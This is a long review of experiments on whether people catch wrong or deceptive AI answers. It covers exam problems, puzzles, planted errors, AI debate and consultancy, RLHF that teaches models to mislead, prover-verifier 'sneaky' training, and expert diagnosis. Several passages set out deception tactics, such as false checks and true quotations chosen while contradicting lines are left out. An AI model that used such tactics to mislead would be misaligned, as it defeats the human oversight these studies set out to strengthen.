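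To find the error, a reader has to notice a single minus sign in the first step. Steps 2 to 4 each follow correctly from the line before, so someone who skims the first step and reads the rest carefully will find nothing wrong.

A reader who judges by appearance accepts the incorrect solution because its familiar method and whole-number answer make it look almost the same as a correct one.

A deceiver could also add a false check, such as "Substituting back: 80 − 48 − 12 = 20". The arithmetic is right, but it tests 16 in the equation from step 1, not the original equation. A reader who had planned to recompute the answer might see this line and decide not to.

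Not every problem is so easy to check. One of Palod and colleagues' exam problems asks for the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The full solution needs a symmetry argument and two rounds of integration by parts. A quicker way to rule out the three wrong options, which are all above 4, is to notice that the curve never rises above 0.55 on an interval about 3.1 wide, so the area must be less than 1.8. But only someone at ease with calculus is likely to think of this.

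### Exam problems that few readers could solve

Palod and colleagues gave mathematics, physics and chemistry problems to about 25 high-school graduates in each of five conditions and paid them 25 cents for every AI answer they judged correctly. The AI's wrong answers were mistakes, not deliberate deception.

One group saw only the AI's answer. A second group also saw a one-sided explanation, written afterwards to defend the answer. Other groups saw the reasoning trace (the text the model generated while working on the problem), a summary of that trace, or arguments both for and against the answer.

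| What people saw | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Readers who saw only the AI's answer accepted 60.4 per cent of the right answers and rejected 45.8 per cent of the wrong ones. Because half of the answers were wrong, their overall accuracy was the average of these two figures, 53.1 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so it hardly helped these readers that each problem had a provable answer.

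The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 percentage points and of right answers by 13.6. Each figure is based on only about 100 judgments. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 18 for wrong answers, and a rise of about 1 to 27 points for right answers. The two increases differ by only about one standard error, so the experiment can't show that one-sided explanations raise acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

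Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations lead people to accept answers whether or not they are right. The table supports this only weakly, because the trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was also highest, at 47.3 per cent, among people who saw no explanation.

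The evidence is stronger for the comparison between the one-sided explanation and arguments for and against. People who saw both sides accepted wrong answers 11 percentage points less often than those who saw only one (p = 0.017 in a regression that allows for differences between people and problems). Compared with the answer alone, the two-sided version reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only 7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.156).

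The results combine mathematics, physics and chemistry, so they can't show whether people were better at judging one subject than the others. Palod and colleagues do separate the results by how well people said they knew the problem. People gave these ratings beforehand, which makes them more reliable than the ratings in Danry and colleagues' experiment, which people gave afterwards.

| Accuracy, by what people said beforehand | Answer only | One-sided explanation | Reasoning trace | Summary | For and against |
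|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 76.9% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it given more time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 64.0% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |

When people saw only the answer, without an explanation, those who said they knew the solution were right 80 per cent of the time, while everyone else did no better than chance. People who thought they could solve the problem with more time were no more accurate than those who said they couldn't solve it at all. They either overestimated their ability or had the skill and didn't use it.

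The groups in this table are small. For example, 76.9 per cent could be 10 judgments out of 13 or 20 out of 26, so the differences between explanations within a row may mean little. People who claimed to know the answer also had to write it down before seeing the AI's answer. Committing to an answer may have helped them resist a different one, regardless of how much they knew.

Many people seem to have relied on how the AI's reasoning looked. When they called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted about 84 per cent of wrong answers and 89 per cent of right ones, compared with about 22 and 53 per cent when they called it unhelpful. The gap was smaller for one-sided explanations, where people accepted about 60 per cent of wrong answers when they called the explanation helpful and 50 per cent when they called it unhelpful. These rates are calculated from the published percentages. However,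 people rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The exam problems were too hard for most participants to check. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used much easier questions, adapted from the cognitive reflection test. Gizmodo gives a well-known example of the type: if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time. Many people first think of 100 minutes, but anyone who works out what one machine does can confirm the right answer.

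In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale, so the wrong answers were deliberately deceptive.

People working alone got 45.8 per cent right. Accuracy was 71.0 per cent when the chatbot was set to give the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give the wrong one. These figures include the attempts in which people did not open the chat, nearly half of the total. Honest advice corrected 46 per cent of the answers that would have been wrong, while deceptive advice spoiled 31 per cent of those that would have been right. Honest advice also had the larger proportional effect in the quiz with Claude.

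When people did consult the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. This figure overstates its influence, because the chatbot always gave the mistake that people tend to make anyway. A fairer estimate uses the overall fall in accuracy. People consulted the chatbot in 52.8 per cent of the attempts for which it was set to be wrong. If it affected only those attempts, its wrong answers lowered accuracy in them by about 27 points:

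(45.8 − 31.5) ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27

That is still a large effect for puzzles that need no specialist knowledge. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong. The experiment didn't test the chatbot's answers without rationales, so it can't show how much the rationales contributed.

Lack of time does not seem to explain the result. In a second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had no limit. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3 per cent of the time with the limit and 74.6 per cent without it.

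A third experiment gave some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. Shaw and Nave see this as evidence that motivation and feedback make people examine the chatbot's answers more closely. But the same treatment also made people better at solving puzzles alone:

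| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 28% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 29% |

People who received payment and feedback got more answers right, but when the chatbot was wrong, they lost about the same share of the answers they would otherwise have got right. The accuracy figures for working alone come from one puzzle per person, so the last column is only approximate. Even so, payment and feedback seem to have improved people's general reasoning more than their resistance to bad advice.

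The evidence on ability is mixed too. In the first experiment, people who did better on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, but the second experiment found no such relationship.

### When checking is cheap

One explanation is that people weigh the effort of checking against the chance of being wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four possible exits from a maze was the true one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the AI's choice of exit, while others also saw its route. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

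Highlighting the route led participants to accept fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, where following a coloured line was much quicker than solving the maze unaided. It made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help at any size, presumably because following them took about as much effort as solving the maze. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze was raised from 1 cent to 50 cents.

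In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Fifteen people are too few to establish that the true rate is zero, but the result suggests that people rarely follow an AI when its mistake is obvious.

These experiments help to explain why an explanation can protect people in one task and mislead them in another. However, the explanations in the maze tasks accurately showed the AI's route, including the point where it failed, which someone trying to deceive would hide.

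### Finding a planted error

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 American undergraduates to check solutions to school mathematics word problems, such as finding the area of a bathroom from the number and size of its tiles. All the students had taken a mathematics course beyond high school. Each saw ten solutions of four to seven steps and had no time limit. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, such as a wrong sum, a missing step or a misread quantity.

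Students saw the same reasoning as ordinary text, highlighted steps, lines of code, or a diagram that linked each quantity to the ones it came from, with different students seeing different formats.

| Format | Judged correctly | Found the false step | Average time | Wrong solutions accepted (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 seconds | 18–29% |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 seconds | 10–22% |
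| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 seconds | 8–19% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 seconds | 5–16% |

The last column is a calculation from the published accuracy. Nine solutions in ten were wrong, so:

wrong solutions accepted = 1 − (accuracy − 0.1 × share of right solutions accepted) ÷ 0.9

The range covers every possible result on the one correct solution. Even at the lower end, students reading ordinary text missed almost one in five errors, even though the problems were meant for children and the students had been told to look for mistakes. They might well miss more in everyday use, where most answers are right and nobody has told them to expect an error.

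The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because most of the solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90 per cent, higher than any group. The paper also appears to contain a statistical error, because it reports the same overall test result for accuracy, for finding the false step and for time. However, the separate comparison between the diagram and ordinary text shows a clear difference (p = 0.003 for accuracy).

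This experiment kept the problems and reasoning the same and changed only how easy the reasoning was to check, so it comes close to a clean test of verifiability. Students with the diagram caught more errors without taking longer. The newer formats also added a problem summary and colour-coded quantities, so it is unclear which feature helped most.

Students needed about 65 seconds to check a short solution in ordinary text, or roughly 12 seconds per step. Current AI systems can produce much longer reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of a tool for tracing errors in such reasoning, describes a 97-step solution to one calculation problem. At the students' pace, checking it once would take about 19 minutes, and harder steps would take longer.

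Long solutions also make it harder to tell whether the final answer depends on a false step. In the 97-step example, an early mistake carried into later steps, and the model repeatedly tried to correct itself.

People don't always lose trust when they notice a mistake. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students reported five mistakes by an AI tutor and five by a human one. They thought less of a tutor that made a mistake, but they usually explained it away or played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. One AI tutor accepted a description of some code that said "non-string" where it should have said "string". The student noticed only after comparing the description with model answers the tutor supplied. These mistakes were accidental, and ten cases are too few to show how often students overlook them.

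### Training an AI to hide the error

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to produce wrong solutions that were as convincing as possible. They used school mathematics problems, as Zhou and colleagues did, but Zhou and colleagues' planted errors were not designed to be hard to find.

In training, a small model first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger model then wrote solutions in one of two roles. It earned the most reward for solutions that the small model rated as convincing, provided they were right in the helpful role or wrong in the "sneaky" role. The small model then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

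As training went on, people with limited time became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions and more accurate at judging the helpful ones. GPT-4 also rated the steps in the sneaky solutions as increasingly correct, which suggests that the errors were becoming subtler. The people were never part of the training, so a deceiver could learn to fool human readers by practising on a small AI model.

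Honest solutions can also become hard to check. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer, its accuracy rose but people found its solutions harder to check. Training it to convince a small model kept its solutions readable, with some loss of accuracy.

The judges in this experiment had to assess the working under time pressure, when a well-hidden error is most likely to mislead. A reader who can test the answer directly can still find that it is wrong, however well the error is hidden. In the algebra example, the reader can do this by substituting 16 into the original equation.

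## Reading comprehension with and without the text

Experimenters can make answers to reading comprehension questions easier or harder to check by showing people the text, showing it briefly or hiding it. When researchers hid the text, skilled advisers who argued for the wrong answer persuaded people roughly 40 per cent of the time. Adding an opponent who argued for the right answer cut that to between 12 and 16 per cent. In one experiment, even readers who had the text for three minutes accepted between 41 and 70 per cent of an AI's wrong answers.

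### Long stories and hard questions

These experiments took their questions from the *QuALITY* dataset (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Experienced writers read texts of roughly 4,000 words on average and wrote questions with four options. Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and few readers today would know them.

Two groups then tested each question. One had 45 seconds, enough only to skim the text or search it for a keyword, and the other read the whole text with no time limit. Pang and colleagues classed a question as hard if most of the 45-second group got it wrong. About half of the 6,737 questions were hard. When three new readers studied the full text, their majority answer was right on 97.0 per cent of the easy questions and 89.1 per cent of the hard ones.

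The later experiments kept only two options per question, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. The person who chooses between them, called the judge, would be right 50 per cent of the time by guessing. In a debate, two debaters each argue for a different answer. A consultant is a single adviser whom the researchers assign to argue for one answer, which is wrong half of the time.

A consultant assigned to argue for the wrong answer is the closest match to a deceptive explanation. Researchers designed these set-ups to study how people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves, so they often report only the average result across right and wrong advice.

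### How a true quotation can support a wrong answer

Suppose a story contains these invented lines, several pages apart:

> Mara signed the transfer papers before breakfast. "I've always wanted to see Titan," she told the clerk.
>
> On the ship, she wrote to her brother. "If I had stayed, they would have stopped Dad's pension."

The question is why Mara leaves. The right answer is that she wants to protect her father's pension, and the wrong one is that she has long dreamed of the journey. An adviser can defend the wrong answer without misquoting anything:

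1. The adviser quotes "I've always wanted to see Titan". The words are in the story, so they pass any check for accuracy.
2. The adviser adds an interpretation: Mara signed before breakfast because she could hardly wait.
3. The adviser leaves out the letter.
4. A judge without the story looks for a flaw. The quotation is real and the interpretation is reasonable, so there is nothing to find.
5. The judge asks whether Mara was reluctant to go. The adviser points again to what she told the clerk.

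An honest adviser could have said exactly the same things if the letter did not exist, so the judge cannot tell the two situations apart. An opponent could settle the question by quoting one sentence from the letter.

Even with the story, a hurried reader can still be misled. A search for "Titan" would find the conversation with the clerk but not the letter, which doesn't contain the word, so the wrong answer would look better. QuALITY's hard questions are those that most people get wrong when they have time only for this kind of check.

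### Readers who had the text for a few minutes

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. At a typical 250 words per minute, a worker could read less than a tenth of a 4,000-word story in that time.

Some workers saw only the story. Others also saw short quotations supporting each answer, and a third group saw the quotations with an argument for each answer. Professional writers, not an AI, wrote the arguments. They earned 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, but 10 cents for a right one, because wrong answers were harder to defend.

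Accuracy with the story alone was 63 to 70 per cent, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Quotations raised accuracy to 72 to 74 per cent, but adding arguments to the quotations did not raise it further, with accuracy at 68 to 72 per cent. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the researchers added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They chose the 16 best judges from a pilot and allowed them five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw the story and quotations were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.1 per cent, and otherwise declined to answer. With arguments, they were right 72.8 per cent of the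 time and wrong 20.4 per cent. The counter-arguments barely changed these figures, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

One question from this experiment had a wrong answer supported by a true quotation. An alien ship has captured some humans, and judges had to say what the ship's main concern was. The wrong option was to deliver the passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. Its defender quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically demand this. The counter-argument included another quotation, in which the ship tells the passengers that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

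A misleading argument and an honest one, taken together, made little difference to judges who could already see the story and the main quotations. Neither experiment had judges hear only the argument for the wrong answer, so the results can't show how much harm a deceptive argument does by itself.

### Readers who never saw the text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did not let judges read any of the story. Its 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as judges and debaters. Debaters and consultants could read the story and show the judge short extracts, which the software highlighted so the judge knew they were exact quotations. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round.

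Before hearing any arguments, judges nearly always gave each answer close to a 50 per cent chance, so on their own they would have done little better than guess. With a human consultant, judges were right 74 per cent of the time on average, but only 60 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

Half of the consultants were honest, so accuracy with an honest one must have been about 88 per cent. The total effect of deception on accuracy was then:

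88 − 60 = 28 percentage points

Judges still did better with a dishonest consultant than they would have by guessing. They knew any consultant might be lying, and they could keep asking for quotations. A dishonest consultant who refused to answer would have given the judge a clue, because an honest consultant has no reason to refuse.

Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a consultant, again with human judges. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. This difference could easily be chance, because each figure rests on only about 38 conversations. But GPT-4 was clearly worse at deceiving judges than the human consultants were, by about three standard errors on a rough calculation. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who noticed a clumsy lie could infer that GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer.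 GPT-4 is a model from 2023, and in the later quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude deceived people more successfully than human persuaders did.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI for all the debaters and consultants and tried to make them more convincing. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy without access to the story picked the most persuasive. The 21 human judges read up to 900 words of argument per question but never saw the story. They were right 60 per cent of the time with no arguments, 78 per cent with a consultant and 88 per cent with a debate.

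The 78 per cent is again an average over right and wrong advice. Khan and colleagues show the accuracy for wrong advice only in a chart without printed values, but their other figures narrow it down. Judges erred in 22 per cent of consultancies. If all of those errors had happened with consultants who argued for the wrong answer, who made up about half of the total, judges would have accepted this share of wrong answers:

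0.22 ÷ 0.5 = 44 per cent

In 74 per cent of the errors, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Those errors alone give a lower limit:

(0.74 × 0.22) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 33 per cent

Judges therefore accepted between 33 and 44 per cent of wrong answers, close to the 40 per cent for human consultants in the earlier experiment.

| Experiment | What the judge could see | Limit | Right with no arguments | Right when a lone adviser was wrong | Right with both sides |
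|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Story and quotations | 90 seconds | 72–74% (63–70% without quotations) | Not tested | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Story and quotations | 5 minutes per judgment | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | Quotations only | Judge chose when to stop | About 50% (estimated) | 60% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Quotations only | Judge chose when to stop | About 50% (estimated) | 87% | 78% |
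| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 900 words | 60% | 56–67% (calculated) | 88% |

### What verified quotations can and cannot do

Khan and colleagues' software compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It marked exact matches as verified, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. They point out that without such a check, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true.

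They tested the value of quotations using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Its accuracy fell when it saw arguments without quotations and rose when it saw quotations without arguments. Free text apparently helped the wrong side more than the right one. Human judges did not take part in this test, but 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations. The workers in Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment also did best with quotations alone.

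Verification shows that the quoted words are in the story, but not whether another line changes their meaning, as the letter does in Mara's case. Khan and colleagues describe dishonest consultants who took advantage of this by choosing quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoiding those that would have disproved it.

More quotations would not necessarily have helped. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed more new text per round than a pair of debaters did, about 400 characters compared with 360. Yet in 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judges had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

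As Khan and colleagues selected consultants' arguments more strictly for persuasiveness, GPT-4-Turbo became a less accurate judge, because the selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. In debates, the same kind of selection made the judge more accurate.

### Access to the text or an opponent

The published averages understate how much an opponent protects people from deception. In both experiments that hid the story, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the consultancy average includes honest consultants, who were half of the total. Someone always defends the wrong answer in a debate, so whenever the judge errs, the judge has accepted a dishonest adviser's answer. Adding an opponent to a dishonest adviser cut the rate of these errors from 40 to 16 per cent with human advisers, and from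 between 33 and 44 per cent to 12 per cent with GPT-4-Turbo.

An opponent may also make judges less accurate when the adviser is honest. Judges were right about 88 per cent of the time with an honest human consultant and 84 per cent of the time in human debates, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

Judges' own questions were a poor substitute for an opponent. In some of Khan and colleagues' sessions, judges questioned the AI themselves, while in others they read a finished transcript. Accuracy was the same in both kinds of debate and did not differ significantly between the two kinds of consultancy. An opponent who has read the story already knows about a missing line, whereas a judge has to suspect that the line exists before asking about it.

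Honest debaters sometimes missed the line as well. Michael and colleagues found that in 46 per cent of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the AI arguing for the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly in 67 per cent of the mistaken debate judgments. Some judges also ended the debate too soon. A quarter of the errors in human debates came after a single round, before either debater had replied to the other.

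It is harder to say how much having the text protects readers. By majority vote, readers with unlimited time got 89.1 per cent of the hard questions right, about the same as individual judges who heard a debate without seeing the story. However, the readers chose between four options and faced no deceptive argument. None of these experiments combined access to the whole story, enough time to read it and a lone adviser arguing for the wrong answer.

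Parrish and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of access to the text. In the pilot for their two-turn experiment, judges answered without the story and then again after up to five minutes with it. But the judges had read arguments for both answers, and the researchers used the pilot to select judges and set time limits, not to measure how much access to the text protected judges from being misled.

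The different results for debate are easier to explain. Parrish and colleagues' judges could see the story and quotations for both answers, so an opponent could add little except more argument. Judges who could not see the story depended on the opponent for lines they had not been shown. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also used different judges and questions.

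Later studies tested arguments for both answers on other subjects. Palod and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept wrong answers to exam problems when they saw arguments for both answers than when they saw a one-sided explanation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that seeing both improved people's accuracy when the AI's own answer was wrong, the case that matters most for deception. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the conversation became more confident, by 20.0 per cent with one AI and 9.9 per cent with two opposing ones.

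Few people have an opinion about an obscure science fiction story before they hear the arguments. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that debate might work less well on people who already have an opinion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examined judges with prior beliefs and found that debate could still lead people to correct those beliefs.

### Reading compared with programming

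In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used the same general method to test reading comprehension and programming. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. A model can earn high ratings with correct answers, but also with wrong answers that look correct.

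Nobody told the models to deceive, so their wrong answers count as mistakes. But training models for approval can favour convincing answers, which a deliberate deceiver would also choose.

In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers, and they could see the text and the AI's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. Each group judged answers that a model gave before and after the training. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, using either people's judgments of similar answers or general preferences between chatbot replies.

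| | Reading, trained on judgments of similar answers | Reading, trained on general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Increase | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |
| Increase as a share of earlier rejections | 41% | 44% | 26% |

The last row is calculated from the published figures. For example, readers in the first column rejected 59.0 per cent of wrong answers before training, and 24.1 ÷ 59.0 is 41 per cent. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increases.

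Someone who guessed between the two reading answers would accept half of the wrong ones. People who had three minutes with the long text did only slightly better than guessing before the training, and clearly worse than guessing afterwards. They also accepted wrong answers at least as often as the judges who never saw the story but could question a dishonest human consultant. The comparison is loose, because those judges had verified quotations, no fixed time limit and good reason to expect lies.

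Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Before the training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. In one, the model started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After the training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. It also picked out real fragments of the text that seemed to support the wrong answer, which caused trouble even for readers who checked them against the passage.

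Programmers had a stronger way to check, because running a program can show that it fails no matter how it is defended. But they could try only a few cases, and in a pilot they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore imitated human approval by rewarding the programming model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. The trained model then wrote wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests people tried. One of these programs looked better to the person checking it than the untrained model's attempt at the same problem, although it passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests and the untrained model's attempt passed 58.3 per cent.

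*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes between checks that can pass a false claim even when carried out correctly and checks that a person carries out wrongly. The programmers' tests often failed in the first way, because they ran properly but covered too few cases. A reader's check fails in the same way if they find a genuine quotation and look no further. A reader who overlooks a contradictory line on the page makes the second kind of error, which more time could help prevent.

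The two tasks had different models, evaluators, time limits and training rewards, so the lower figures for programming do not prove that programs are easier to check than stories. The programming result also comes from only ten people, and the increase in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each reading experiment).

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and especially likely to reward misleading answers. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

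The bugs cast more doubt on where the misleading answers came from than on how people responded to them. People accepted most of the trained model's wrong reading answers, whatever had made those answers convincing. But the increases in the table may reflect how strongly faulty training affected each model, so they are a poor measure of whether people are more vulnerable in reading or programming. The rates from before the training avoid that problem. People still did better in programming, accepting 30 per cent of wrong answers compared with 41 to 47 per cent in reading, but the programmers had more than three times as long to check.

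## Professional experts and work that is hard to check

Most participants in the experiments so far were members of the public or students. Professionals know more and have better tools, but they face harder questions. In medicine, wrong AI advice has misled even very experienced specialists, though less often than beginners. Nobody seems to have compared deceptive with honest explanations among experts in several fields. The controlled studies described here are all medical, so they can't show whether lawyers, scientists or software engineers would respond the same way.

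### Doctors who received planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary diagnostic resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest from the publishers of the New England Journal of Medicine.

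Doctors with sound recommendations put the right diagnosis first 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.1 per cent for those with flawed ones. The second figure appears to include the three cases in which the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, and the cases were about equally hard, accuracy with flawed advice was:

2 × 76.1 − 90.5 ≈ 62 per cent

The planted errors would then have lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points. Some doctors never consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

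The comparison group had correct advice, so the difference is a total effect. It doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone, or whether the AI's reasoning misled them any more than its diagnosis did.

A wrong label can greatly damage expert judgment even when no reasoning accompanies it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

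| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience reduced the effect by more than a third, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Radiologists check a suggested category mainly by looking at the image again, and the suggestion may already have influenced what they see.

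### Whether reasons make wrong advice more convincing

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and a scan. Some radiologists worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. The wrong diagnoses were the model's own mistakes.

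| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no reasoning | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation was right or wrong. The ranked list more than doubled acceptance of wrong diagnoses, while step-by-step reasoning did not noticeably increase it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop thinking of other possibilities because a list of five looks complete.

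However, the formats did not fail on the same cases. GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong in seven cases when it gave a list, five when it gave little reasoning and four when it reasoned step by step. With so few cases, the list may simply have contained more tempting mistakes. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, but this advantage was no longer significant when the analysis included only cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

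*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of written reasons depended on who read them. The researchers asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. When the AI was wrong, a prediction with only a confidence score lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points, and a prediction with written reasons lowered it by 21.1. When the AI was right, the prediction with only a score raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and the one with reasons raised it by 13.4. The reasons made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

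The researchers also gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph. Wrong AI predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whether or not the AI gave reasons. Xu's explanation, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, is that doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas lay people use the AI's reasons to form an opinion.

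That explanation fits poorly with how the doctors performed without the AI. Their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would count as unaffected. The doctors clearly paid attention to the AI, because with its help the share of cases in which their top three diagnoses included the right one rose by 43.5 percentage points. Measuring their resistance would require counting how often the AI's wrong diagnoses appeared in their answers.

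Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. A higher proportion of the students than of the doctors were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. This measure doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge, because someone who knows less will rarely be right when the AI is wrong, whether or not they follow it.

Timing affected the doctors too. The share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its written reasons before making their own diagnosis. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, the researchers had not expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians.

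### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

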